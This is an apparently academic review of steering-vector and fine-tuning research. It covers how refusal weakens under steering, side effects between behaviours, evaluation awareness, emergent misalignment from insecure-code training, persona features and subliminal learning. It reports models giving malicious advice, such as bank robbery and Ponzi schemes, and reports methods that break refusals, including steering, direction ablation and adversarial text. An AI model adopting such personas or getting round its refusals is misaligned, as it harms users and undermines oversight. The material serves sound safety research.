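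| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original trait vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

The corrected vectors had 88% to 113% of the original effect on the trait, depending on the model. The method also worked for a vector that makes answers shorter, a concept with no obvious connection to harm. Steering Qwen2.5-7B with the original vector raised harmful compliance by 8 points, while steering with the corrected one lowered it by 12 points.

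Li and Kasneci conclude that the damage comes from a separable component of the trait vector. But in both Qwen models, removing the learned direction reduced harmful compliance to below its unsteered level. Removing a harmful component should at most restore that level, so the procedure must also add something that strengthens refusal.

A short calculation shows how this can happen. Take a trait vector v at exactly right angles to the refusal direction r, both with length 1, and remove the direction u = 0.1v − 0.995r. Since v·u = 0.1,

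v − (v·u)u = 0.99v + 0.0995r

The new vector still points almost entirely along the trait direction but also slightly toward refusal, even though the original had no overlap with refusal to remove. In the invented example, adding the new vector at a strength of 0.5 would move the harmful request from 12 to about 17. It would move a harmless request from 0 to about 5, which is still below the refusal threshold, so the slight shift toward refusal could also explain why false refusals rose so little.

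The results therefore show that a developer can strengthen these traits without making the model less safe, but they don't establish that the original vector reduced safety because it contained a harmful component.

The learned directions seem to have something in common, as their pairwise cosine similarities ranged from 0.24 to 0.84. Li and Kasneci averaged the directions for the three main traits and removed this average from a sycophancy vector that the optimization had not used. The vector originally raised harmful compliance by 10.6 points, but after the removal it raised it by only 4.7. When they instead removed a direction learned for sycophancy itself, the vector lowered harmful compliance by 5.5 points.

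The results for Llama-3.1-8B are harder to explain with a refusal threshold, because steering in either direction could weaken safety. If a vector lowers the refusal signal, its opposite should raise it. But under one kind of attack, multiplying the trait vectors by 1.5 raised harmful compliance by 30 points on average, and multiplying them by −1.5 raised it by 24. Rescaling might explain why both directions had this effect, since adding a large vector or its opposite shrinks the existing refusal signal by the same factor.

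### Random vectors and poor transfer

For SAE features such as "Portugal", the evidence against simple overlap is more direct. Korznikov and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the 30 features that broke the most refusals in Llama, and found an average of only 0.027. For the seven most effective features it ranged from −0.022 to 0.024, and four of the seven pointed slightly toward refusal. Even a cosine of −0.022 would move a request in the invented example less than 2 units away from refusal at the strength used in their main test.

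A co-author of *The Rogue Scalpel* has given two further arguments against this explanation. The first is that a random direction in 4,096 dimensions has less than one chance in a thousand of being close to the refusal direction, yet 387 of 1,000 random vectors broke at least five refusals. This argument does not account for steering strength, since a large vector can break a refusal without being close to the refusal direction. In the example, a cosine of −0.02 is enough to break a refusal at a strength of 2, and 10% of random vectors have a cosine that low or lower.

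The 387 vectors come from a test at a strength of 0.75, where only about one random vector in 3,000 would break the example's refusal. But margins vary between requests. At that strength, about 40% of random vectors would break the refusal of a request at 8.3, just above the threshold, so five such requests could account for a figure like 387. Different margins could also explain the gap between fraud requests (13%) and requests for sexual content (0.1%), since these rates correspond to requests at about 9.3 and 11.6 in the example.

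Rescaling further weakens the first argument. At a strength of 0.75, it leaves 80% of the refusal signal, and the share of random vectors that break the refusal of a request at 12 rises from 0.03% to about 4%. This is close to the 4.6% that Korznikov and colleagues measured, but only by coincidence, because the numbers in this example are invented. The rarity of close alignment therefore doesn't rule out an explanation based on the refusal direction.

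The co-author's second argument, which is much stronger than the first, is that a vector that breaks one refusal should break others too. If refusal depends on a single threshold, requests can be ranked by how easily their refusals break, and any vector that breaks one refusal must also break every easier one. Korznikov and colleagues mostly didn't find this pattern. Features that broke refusals in the most resistant categories were only somewhat more likely to break refusals in the easier ones.

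The simple version of the threshold account also can't explain why so many features worked. Steering with 817 of the 1,000 features broke at least one refusal. If features are as likely to point toward refusal as away from it, about half of them should only have strengthened it. Rescaling could explain the high count, because it weakens the refusal signal whichever way a feature points. But it can't explain the poor transfer, because it shrinks every request's signal by the same factor and so doesn't change how the requests rank.

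A better explanation may be that different requests rely on different features to produce the refusal signal. The study of which features contribute to the refusal direction in Gemma-2-2B supports this, because they differed from one request to the next. A vector that disturbs one of these features could break some refusals and leave others intact, without overlapping much with the refusal direction. This would also help explain why random steering works best in the early and middle layers, where the model is still assessing the request. But Korznikov and colleagues also found signs that many effective random vectors share a component that weakens refusal more generally, so the features can't be entirely separate.

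### Vectors that developers might actually use

Li and colleagues mostly studied traits that safety researchers worry about. Xiong, He and colleagues instead studied two changes that a company might want to make to its product in *Steering Externalities* (2026): fewer refusals of harmless requests, and answers in JSON, a standard data format. They tested Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B on the 400 harmful requests in the HarmBench collection.

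The first vector came from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with a refusing and a complying opening. Steering Gemma with it reduced refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%. Steering also made the models less safe, raising Llama-3-8B's compliance with harmful requests from 2% to 38.5%. This is not surprising, because the vector is a refusal vector with its sign reversed. The result mainly shows that a developer can't assume a vector is safe just because it was made from harmless data.

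Steering a model toward JSON is a better test of whether an unrelated concept weakens refusal. Xiong and colleagues compared activations for prompts with and without a request for JSON and used the average difference as the steering vector. In Llama-2-7B, steering raised the share of valid JSON answers from 61% to 74% and compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 11.5%. It also raised the success rate of an automated attack from 77% to 89%. These comparisons are with the unsteered model, so they don't show how much a random vector of the same size would have changed the rates.

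To find out where in an answer steering had its effect, Xiong and colleagues used 125 harmful requests with harmful answers written by another model. At each token of an answer, they compared the steered and unsteered models' probabilities for the next token. For both kinds of steering, the difference was largest over the first few tokens and then leveled off. They conclude that steering reduces a "safety margin" at the start of the answer, and that once the model has begun without refusing, it tends to continue that way. We would expect some of this pattern from any intervention, because earlier text constrains the first words of an answer least. However, the early peak was higher for harmful requests than for harmless ones, which suggests that steering particularly affected refusal.

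Xiong and colleagues also describe the margin as a threshold on a score, much like the one in the invented example. In a two-dimensional t-SNE plot of the activations, 61% of harmful requests crossed to the harmless side under compliance steering and 58% under JSON steering. This is weak evidence about the size of any shift, because t-SNE distorts distances. The JSON format may also simply prevent the model's usual refusal without making the request seem harmless, because an answer that starts with a curly bracket can't start with "I'm sorry". Asking the unsteered model for JSON in the prompt would test this.

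The abstract of the ICML 2026 version of *Steering Externalities* adds vectors for truthfulness and reasoning to its examples of benign steering that weakened safety. It also concludes more cautiously that benign steering "can erode" the safety margin, whereas the earlier version said that it does so systematically.

In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) applied five steering methods to four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, trying to reduce false refusals without weakening correct ones. The methods mostly preserved fluency, general knowledge, math ability and refusals of plain harmful requests, but every method made all four models less safe when the requests came with adversarial text.

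One of these methods directly tests the overlap explanation. It computes a false-refusal direction, the average difference between activations for harmless requests that sound dangerous and activations for ordinary harmless requests. It then removes its overlap with the usual refusal direction and ablates what remains from the model's activations. The table shows safety scores before and after this ablation, where 100 means a separate classifier found no harm in the answers.

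| Model | Plain harmful requests | With adversarial text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97 → 94 | 55 → 30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88 → 93 | 60 → 48 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95 → 96 | 92 → 83 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 92 → 96 | 60 → 50 |

Safety on plain harmful requests either hardly changed or improved, which suggests that protecting the refusal direction helps preserve ordinary refusals. But ablating a direction that had no overlap with the refusal direction still reduced safety under attack. A developer who tested only plain harmful requests would have missed that reduction.

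Goyal and Daumé found that adversarial text moves the activations for harmful requests close to those for harmless ones. In the invented example, a disguised request might start at 9 instead of 12, so a much smaller disturbance would stop the model from refusing it. This explains why attacks expose damage that plain requests don't, but not how a direction at right angles to the refusal direction could cause that damage. The cues that make a model wrongly refuse a question about making a prop knife for a play may also help it detect disguised harmful requests. Removing the false refusals would then remove some real protection, even if a developer carefully avoided the refusal direction.

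## Whether honesty and other behaviors move together with refusal

Refusal is one part of safety. If safety is spread through everything a model has learned, steering any one behavior should disturb most of the others, including honesty, as well as abilities such as reasoning. If side effects occur only between certain behaviors, the cause is more likely something those behaviors share or how researchers built the steering vector.

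### Nine groups of behavior

In SteeringSafety, the broadest test, Siu and colleagues used five steering methods to try to make Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B refuse less, hallucinate less or show less demographic bias. They then scored each steered model on the rest of the benchmark's nine groups of behavior.

If steering changes the results on three untargeted datasets by +2, −26 and −4 points, their entanglement score (the root mean square of the changes) is

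√[(2² + 26² + 4²) / 3] = √232 ≈ 15

Without the dataset that fell by 26 points, the score would be about 3. A high score can therefore come from severe damage to one behavior or moderate changes to many. The table breaks the score down in percentage points, leaving out political opinions.

| Behavior measured | Steering refusal | Steering hallucination | Steering bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviors | 12.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
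| Moral judgment | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Honesty (TruthfulQA and sneaking) | 6.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Hallucination | 3.2 | target | 2.2 |
| Bias | 2.8 | 2.9 | target |
| Reasoning | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Refusal | target | 0.8 | 0.7 |

"Social behaviors" covers sycophancy, favoring particular brands, claiming human traits and trying to keep users talking. These deteriorated by up to 76%, and suppressing refusal lowered scores on moral dilemmas by up to 26%. Models became more sycophantic when they refused less, which makes sense because refusing a request and disagreeing with an opinion both mean resisting the user.

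Reasoning changed by less than 2% in every case, which counts against the idea that everything in a model moves together. Siu and colleagues tested long texts separately, but the evidence there is weaker. Llama scored only 26% on that test before steering, about what guessing among four options would give, so the test could hardly have shown a decline.

Suppressing refusal affected most other behaviors, but reducing hallucination or bias hardly affected refusal. This is probably partly because steering worked better on refusal. Two of the methods were very effective at suppressing it, while bias steering closed less than 20% of the gap to a perfect score and hallucination steering often failed. A vector that barely changes its target behavior is likely to have small side effects too. The refusal test also used only unmistakably harmful requests, so it may have missed some loss of refusal.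 Goyal and Daumé found that steering can leave refusals of plain harmful requests intact while weakening them under attack.

Honesty mostly improved when the researchers suppressed refusal. Arditi and colleagues had seen TruthfulQA scores fall after the same kind of intervention, so the improvement may come from the sneaking test. Across all behaviors, harmful side effects outnumbered beneficial ones by 515 to 343 and accounted for 84% of the squared change. Models that start with good scores have more room to get worse, which may explain some of this imbalance.

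The side effects also depended on the model. Suppressing refusal made Llama much more biased and worse at moral judgment but had negligible effects on both in Qwen. Steering against hallucination moved political answers to the left by up to 28% in Gemma and to the right by up to 25% in Llama. These political shifts are hard to interpret because about two thirds of Llama's written answers to the political questions chose neither option. The researchers therefore compared the probabilities the model gave the two options, which may be a poor indication of the opinions it would express.

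Even with the same model and target, the side effects depended on the method. Two methods for making Llama invent fewer facts had opposite effects on how faithfully it followed a text it had just read. Two of the methods that improved Llama's moral judgments also made it more biased. This fits poorly with the character view, since a more moral character should be less prejudiced.

### What the filter and conditional steering change

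These results come mostly from a setting that excludes the most disruptive vectors. Siu and colleagues ran each candidate on harmless instructions and compared the steered and unsteered models' probabilities for the next token, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p(token) · log[p(token) / q(token)]

Here p and q are the two models' probabilities, and the result is zero if they are identical. The researchers discarded any vector with an average above 0.1. This filter still allows noticeable changes, since a vector that turned an even choice between two words into a 30–70 choice would score about 0.09 and pass.

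Without the filter, steering changed refusal and hallucination more effectively, but entanglement often more than doubled. The effects on reasoning were therefore small partly because the filter selected for settings with small side effects. Phi-3 Mini lost much of its accuracy when O'Brien and colleagues strengthened a refusal feature, but such a filter might have rejected their settings.

Conditional steering drops the filter and, like Ding and colleagues' method, steers only on selected prompts, in this case those whose activations have a cosine similarity with a stored vector that passes a threshold. For refusal, this was as effective as unfiltered steering and caused about as little entanglement as filtered steering. It worked less well for bias, because the bias questions resembled the ordinary instructions used to set the threshold, so the steering switched on when it shouldn't have.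 Conditional steering against hallucination still left Llama partly jailbroken, more biased and worse at moral judgment.

As with Ding and colleagues' filter, leaving most untargeted prompts alone doesn't show that the behaviors are separate inside the model. Siu and colleagues describe their analysis as descriptive and suggest superposition as one hypothesis for the side effects, but they make no causal claim. Their scores compare steered models with unsteered ones, so they don't show how large the side effects of an equally disruptive random change would have been.

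### Truthfulness and refusal

*The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) tests the link between honesty and refusal more directly, and its result is less reassuring than the 0.8 points in the table. The researchers trained a small add-on to Llama-3-8B-Instruct on wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions. They restricted the add-on so that it produced a single "hallucination" direction, then subtracted this direction to make the model more truthful. The last two columns show how often the model complied with two sets of harmful requests.

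| Multiple subtracted | TruthfulQA accuracy | AdvBench | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

Mild steering changed little, and the large gains in accuracy came with a collapse in refusals. This fits the small effect in SteeringSafety, whose filter would tend to exclude the strongest settings. A large random vector might also have prevented many refusals, but it is unlikely to have made the answers more accurate.

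Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the trade-off to attention heads that support both wrong answers and refusals. When they disabled 20 of these heads, harmful compliance rose. However, they count withholding information that the model could provide as untruthful, so a model that becomes more truthful in this sense will refuse less almost by definition, at least on sensitive topics.

*IDEEA* (2026) reports that two standard methods of truthfulness steering can also have the opposite effect, making chat models refuse ordinary questions. An answer such as "I have no comment" contains nothing false, so steering toward true answers can produce it. Mahmoud and colleagues found that one of these methods, inference-time intervention, increases harmful compliance. Neither result establishes a fixed relation between honesty and refusal.

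Refusal is more clearly linked to one part of honesty, admitting ignorance. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 sets of four similar prompts. In each set, one prompt asks for something the model can't know, such as a fictional person's phone number, and another asks for something it shouldn't reveal, such as a real person's private number. The other two are answerable versions of these. The researchers subtracted the activations for the answerable prompts to get one direction for "I don't know" refusals and another for safety refusals.

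The directions for safety refusals and "I don't know" refusals had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 across six models at the layer where they agreed most. A probe trained to recognize safety refusals also recognized "I don't know" refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy. A probe trained on "I don't know" refusals recognized safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, where chance is 50%. The models seem to use much of the same signal for both kinds of refusal, with additional information about the reason in later layers. The researchers kept only prompts on which all six models behaved as intended, which excluded borderline cases where the two kinds of refusal might be less similar.

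### Disagreeing with true statements

A vector that reduces sycophancy could make a model less deferential, or it could just make the model disagree more. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) separated these possibilities by presenting Llama-3-8B-Instruct with both sides of each topic. For example, the user prefers cats to dogs in one conversation and dogs to cats in another. Agreeing with both is a sign of sycophancy. Testing only one side can be misleading. The model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies, but it usually rejected the opposite opinion, so it seems to have had a real preference for books.

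The steering vector was the difference between the model's average activations before it disagreed and before it agreed. At the main strength, it reduced agreement on sycophantic topics by 89%. It also reduced agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 14% to 20% depending on the calculation. The unsteered model agreed with both kinds of statement more than 90% of the time, so different starting rates don't explain the gap. In a smaller test, the steering vector produced a gap of 75 points between the two kinds, compared with 7 for a random vector.

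The side effect was larger in a neutral conversation. In the main experiment, the prompt had cast the model as a friend having a casual chat. With a neutral prompt, the model showed almost no sycophancy even before steering, but steering at half the main strength reduced its agreement with true statements from 100% to 70%. Under the casual prompt, the same strength reduced agreement by only 3%. A developer who always used this vector would therefore do the most damage in conversations with little sycophancy to remove.

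The model's activations for sycophantic and factual agreement varied along mostly separate directions, with about half the overlap Buchan found when splitting the same activations at random. Yet the steering vector overlapped almost equally with both. This suggests that the vector caused the side effect, because it came from contrasting agreement with disagreement, regardless of whether the statement was true. A vector that contrasts sycophantic with factual agreement might work better, but Buchan did not test one. Steering was also too weak in a second model, Mistral-7B, to check the result there.

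### Sycophancy and recognizing a test

Sycophancy may also be linked to evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that someone is testing it. Researchers often interpret a model's better behavior under observation as a sign of scheming. Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) propose in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* that the model may instead be trying to give researchers what they seem to want.

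Researchers wrote programming prompts in the style of either an AI researcher or an ordinary user, and told OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b to add type hints to its Python code if it suspected a test. They used these hints, which are short notes on what kind of data each variable holds, to measure how well the model told the two styles apart. Strengthening SAE features associated with sycophancy improved the model's ability to do this about as much as strengthening features associated with scheming.

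This is weaker evidence for a general link than it seems, because the "sycophancy" features came from prompts about what evaluators want, performing for an audience and how someone will rate an answer. Such features would be expected to evoke the idea of tests in a model. Baek and colleagues compare both groups only with the unsteered model, so other features might have had a similar effect.

A second experiment avoids these problems. The researchers trained four models on ordinary sycophantic answers, and all four became better at recognizing tests, although the increase in GPT-OSS-20b could be due to chance. Measures of misalignment, including compliance with harmful requests and willingness to lie, rose by less than 5 points. Sycophancy and evaluation awareness therefore rose together while refusal and honesty changed little, which is consistent with only certain pairs of behaviors being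 coupled.

### What models say about risk and what they do

The best-controlled evidence for separation comes from Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026). *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* tests whether steering a model to describe itself as a risk-taker also makes it take risks. The study used four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, two questionnaires and two games. In the games, the model decides how many cards to turn over or how far to pump up a balloon, earning more with each step until it hits a losing card or the balloon bursts.

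They added each vector and then its opposite, and measured the difference:

swing = result(+α) − result(−α)

They compared this with the swings from eight random directions per model, and counted an effect only if it went the intended way and was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the random average.

Vectors built from descriptions of personality passed this test in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but in none of the 40 combinations involving a game. Increasing the steering strength up to eightfold didn't make them affect the games. Vectors built from the model's own choices in a game passed in all 16 game combinations, with a median effect of 42 standard deviations, but their median effect on the questionnaires was only 1.8 standard deviations.

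Only vectors built from game instructions, such as to flip as many cards as possible, affected both. Much of their effect on behavior came from simple shortcuts, particularly a preference for larger quantities. When the researchers removed 12 such shortcuts, these vectors kept 32% of their effect on the games, while the vectors built from the model's choices kept 74%.

These results favor separability and are a problem for the simplest version of the character view. On that view, if a description of a bold person makes the Assistant bolder, its choices should change along with its questionnaire answers. However, emotion vectors built from stories did change how often models cheated, so descriptions can affect behavior in some cases. Each game choice here was a single decision, read from the probabilities of possible answers, whereas the cheating took place over longer tasks.

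However, the vectors built from game choices may not represent risk-taking in general. They kept only 7% of their effect when Kocielnik and colleagues applied them to the other game. They may mostly capture how the model plays one game, which would make it less surprising that they don't change how the model describes itself.

The researchers also combined a vector that changes behavior with one that changes self-description. When both vectors pushed in the same direction, behavior and self-description moved together in 91% of cases. When the researchers reversed the self-description vector, behavior and self-description moved in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model, so a model could describe itself as more cautious while taking more risk.

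### When an apparent direction is overfitted

All of these comparisons assume that a vector captures something real about the behavior it is named after. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) show that this assumption can fail. They asked Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B trivia questions, then challenged the answers with messages such as "Are you sure?" Both models switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in more than 40% of cases. They looked for a direction that predicted, before the second answer, whether the model would give in.

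They scored each direction by the chance that it ranks a random case of giving in above a random case of holding firm, so 0.5 means guessing. In a pilot with 52 cases from Qwen, the direction scored 0.81 on the data used to build it but only 0.53 on held-out questions. Activations in this model have 1,536 dimensions, and with so many more dimensions than cases, a direction can separate almost any labeling of the data used to build it. With the full samples, the best held-out scores were 0.58 in Qwen and 0.55 in Llama, close to what shuffled labels produced. The same procedure found a direction for whether a challenge was present, which scored 1.00, so the method itself worked.

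Models may still have an internal representation of giving in, since both models were very small and the researchers looked only for a single direction at one position in the text. But the result shows that a direction needs testing on new questions before we can trust that its name describes it. Buchan's vector generalized better. Its effects on 12 new topics closely matched predictions made from the original topics (r = 0.84).

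Overfitting can also make behaviors look more separate than they are. Suppose two vectors estimate exactly the same direction, but each contains independent noise k times as long as the signal. Their expected cosine similarity is about

1 / (1 + k²)

which is 0.5 for k = 1 and only 0.1 for k = 3. Two noisy vectors for the same thing could therefore pass for unrelated concepts. This is unlikely to explain the risk-taking results, where vectors affecting the same kind of outcome were much better aligned than vectors affecting different kinds, and where the effects themselves differed. It is a greater concern in studies that rely on cosine similarity alone.

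## Whether training on one thing changes safety elsewhere

Training experiments test whether the entanglement seen in steering also appears when a model learns from examples. This matters because few people use steered models, while everyone who uses a chatbot uses a model trained in several stages. If concepts were entangled only when an experimenter adds large vectors, developers could avoid the problem by not steering.

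### Harmless data and lost refusals

Qi and colleagues showed early on that fine-tuning aligned models on ordinary, widely used datasets can make them less likely to refuse harmful requests (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, 2023). *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that a small amount of data can be enough to cause this effect, and that it also occurs with LoRA, a low-compute fine-tuning method that many later experiments use.

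LoRA leaves a model's original weight matrix W₀ unchanged and learns an addition to it:

W = W₀ + c·B·A

Here c is a constant, r is the rank, B has r columns, and A has r rows. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, rank 8 means training about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. At rank 1, the addition can change the matrix's output along only one direction, so it works much like steering with a strength that depends on the input.

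This fragility fits the view that safety is spread through the model, but the other two views can also explain it. Training on thousands of examples in which the assistant always complies could specifically weaken a small refusal mechanism, or it could teach the model that it plays a character who always complies.

### Insecure code and malicious answers

Emergent misalignment is harder to explain. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that had a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

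To find out what causes this, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues repeated the experiment at OpenAI with more controls (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They compared insecure code with secure code written for the same requests. They also made datasets in eight other domains, including health, car maintenance and math, with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each question. They tested the fine-tuned models on 44 prompts such as "If you were ruler of the world, what are some things you'd do?" An answer counted as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

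Fine-tuning GPT-4o on each dataset of wrong answers made it broadly misaligned. Fine-tuning on correct answers about the same topics did not, which shows that the wrong answers caused the misalignment. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

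In datasets of a fixed size, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were wrong, but only when 75% of the code answers were insecure. Wang and colleagues also report that Turner and colleagues (2025) got misaligned answers 40% of the time from models with as few as 14 billion parameters, while 99% of the answers stayed coherent. A rank-1 addition to a single weight matrix was enough to cause misalignment.

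Damage to a refusal mechanism can't be the main cause of the broad misalignment. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had never trained to refuse. Before fine-tuning, it scored 7% on the misalignment measure because of a few narrow problems, such as suggesting suicide to vulnerable users. After fine-tuning on wrong answers, it became about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version did after the same training.

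A model can also become misaligned without copying malicious text. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers. The model wrote its own answers and received only a score, which was higher for worse answers, and it became broadly misaligned. The researchers suggest that this simple signal was enough because the model already had a representation of misaligned behavior that training could strengthen.

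### The persona features

The researchers looked for this representation using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on GPT-4o's activations on pretraining text. For each feature, they measured how much its average activation on the 44 prompts rose after fine-tuning on wrong answers. They took 1,000 features with large increases, steered the original GPT-4o with each one, and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while at least 90% of the answers stayed coherent.

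The strongest of the ten features activates on toxic speech from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its activation had risen in every misaligned model they examined, by enough to separate these models perfectly from the aligned ones. Several of the other nine respond to sarcasm, including long passages of sarcastic bad advice.

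Their explanation is close to the character view. Strengthening a malicious character that the model learned in pretraining is an efficient way to make wrong answers more likely. The same character also gives harmful advice on other subjects, such as robbing banks, so the misbehavior spreads. Some of o3-mini's written reasoning fits this account. After training on bad answers, the model sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona" or to "AntiGPT".

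Wang and colleagues selected the features for their effect on misalignment and interpreted them only afterward, so the procedure didn't guarantee that the features would concern characters. But some of the ten are only loosely related to characters, such as one that responds to first-person narrative and another that responds to miscellaneous fiction. No single feature reproduced the full pattern of misbehavior. The toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, whereas one of the sarcasm features did increase factual errors.

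The effect was also easy to reverse. Training the insecure-code model on secure code, four examples at a time, lowered its misalignment score to 0.1% after 35 steps. Training it on correct health advice instead lowered the score to 0.5% in the same number of steps. Although its broad misalignment had mostly disappeared, the model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code.

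*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason for caution about such quick recoveries. In its experiments, a few good examples also seemed to erase misalignment almost at once, but largely because the two kinds of training data had answers of different lengths. The paper also found only limited evidence for stable internal signs of emergent misalignment, whereas the toxic persona feature separated Wang and colleagues' aligned and misaligned models without error. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that misalignment scores vary substantially between judges rating the same answers, and that the usual measure doesn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability.

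*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) uses a different method to support the idea that fine-tuning draws on what pretraining has built. It compares each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base version, for models trained to show emergent misalignment, backdoors (behaviors that appear only when a trigger is present) or traits picked up from another model's output. It concludes that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons acquired in pretraining. If so, the side effects of training depend on what else those neurons already do, whether or not they represent characters.

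### Producing the effect by steering

If fine-tuning mainly strengthens something already in the model, adding the right vector to an unmodified model should have a similar effect. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, tested this. They fine-tuned a model on the insecure code, ran the fine-tuned and original models on the same 6,000 programming requests, and averaged the difference in activations:

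v = average over requests of [h(fine-tuned model) − h(original model)]

They then added three times this vector to the original model's activations at several layers, while the model read the prompt and wrote the first few tokens of its answer. The table shows how often four of the six models gave coherent harmful answers to the requests in StrongREJECT.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Steered |
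|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma3-12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% |

In all six models, the steered version complied more often than the fine-tuned one. Its harmful answers also contained less stray code. Vectors from models fine-tuned on secure code had no comparable effect. But these vectors may be shorter if training on secure code changes the model less, so comparing vectors of equal length would be more convincing.

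The result shows that one average shift in activations, measured on programming requests, is enough to weaken refusals of requests about disinformation or illegal goods. Because this steering vector comes from a model the researchers had already fine-tuned, the result doesn't show that steering can replace training as a cause.

Steering also exaggerated the coupling. In Qwen3.5-27B, Cao and colleagues added the vectors at four consecutive layers. Each addition carries over to later layers, so if the vectors at neighboring layers are similar, the total shift was up to 12 times the shift that fine-tuning caused. In Llama and Gemma, fine-tuning on insecure code did not raise harmful compliance on StrongREJECT, but it did raise it by about 4 points on a second set of harmful requests. Anyone who tested only the steered versions of these two models would greatly overestimate how much this training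 weakens refusal.

The experiment measures something closer to lost refusals than to emergent misalignment in the original sense. Cao and colleagues note, citing a 2026 follow-up by Betley and colleagues, that a model can keep refusing direct harmful requests while becoming more malicious in open-ended conversation. Llama's results after ordinary fine-tuning would be consistent with that, but StrongREJECT has no open-ended questions that could confirm it.

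### Traits that pass through numbers

A trait can spread from one model to another through training data that contains nothing bad and has no visible connection to the trait. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a teacher model with some trait produces such data, and a student model trained on it acquires the trait. The main condition is that the teacher and student share a base model.

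Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied subliminal learning mostly in Qwen2.5-7B. They told the teacher model that it loved a particular animal and asked it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They kept only the answers that consisted entirely of correctly formatted numbers, trained the student model on 10,000 of them, and then asked it about its favorite animal.

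A short calculation suggests why the base model matters. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small change d. Let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on the number sequences respond to small changes in its weights, so that the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about J·d. One training step of size η that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by

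η·Jᵀ·J·d

The overlap between this change and the teacher's own is

d·(η·Jᵀ·J·d) = η·‖J·d‖²

which is never negative. The student's weights therefore move at least slightly toward the teacher's, whatever the training text is about. If the student started from a different base model, its weights wouldn't correspond to the teacher's and the argument would fail. The calculation is only a rough guide to the animal experiments, where the teacher's preference comes from a prompt and not from a change in its weights.

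It also can't predict how much of the trait will reach the student, which Nief and colleagues found depends heavily on the training method. Qwen normally named wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher that loved wolves, it named them in 1% at LoRA rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. Full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, didn't transmit traits at all. Nief and colleagues suggest that at some ranks the student learns an entangled solution, in which it matches the teacher's numbers by taking on the teacher's preference. With more freedom to change its weights, the student can presumably match the numbers without the preference.

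The effect was just as sensitive to context. In the wolf experiment, the student trained with Qwen's standard opening instruction, "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." When the researchers left this instruction out of the test, the figure fell from 50% to 13%. For cats and eagles, switching on the LoRA addition only at the word "Qwen" in the instruction preserved most of the effect, and switching it on everywhere else removed it. The student had thus learned to prefer an animal when a particular word was present, a much narrower change than a general shift in preferences. The researchers found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1.

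They therefore call subliminal learning a fragile artifact. That claim may be too strong for models they couldn't examine, because Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works.

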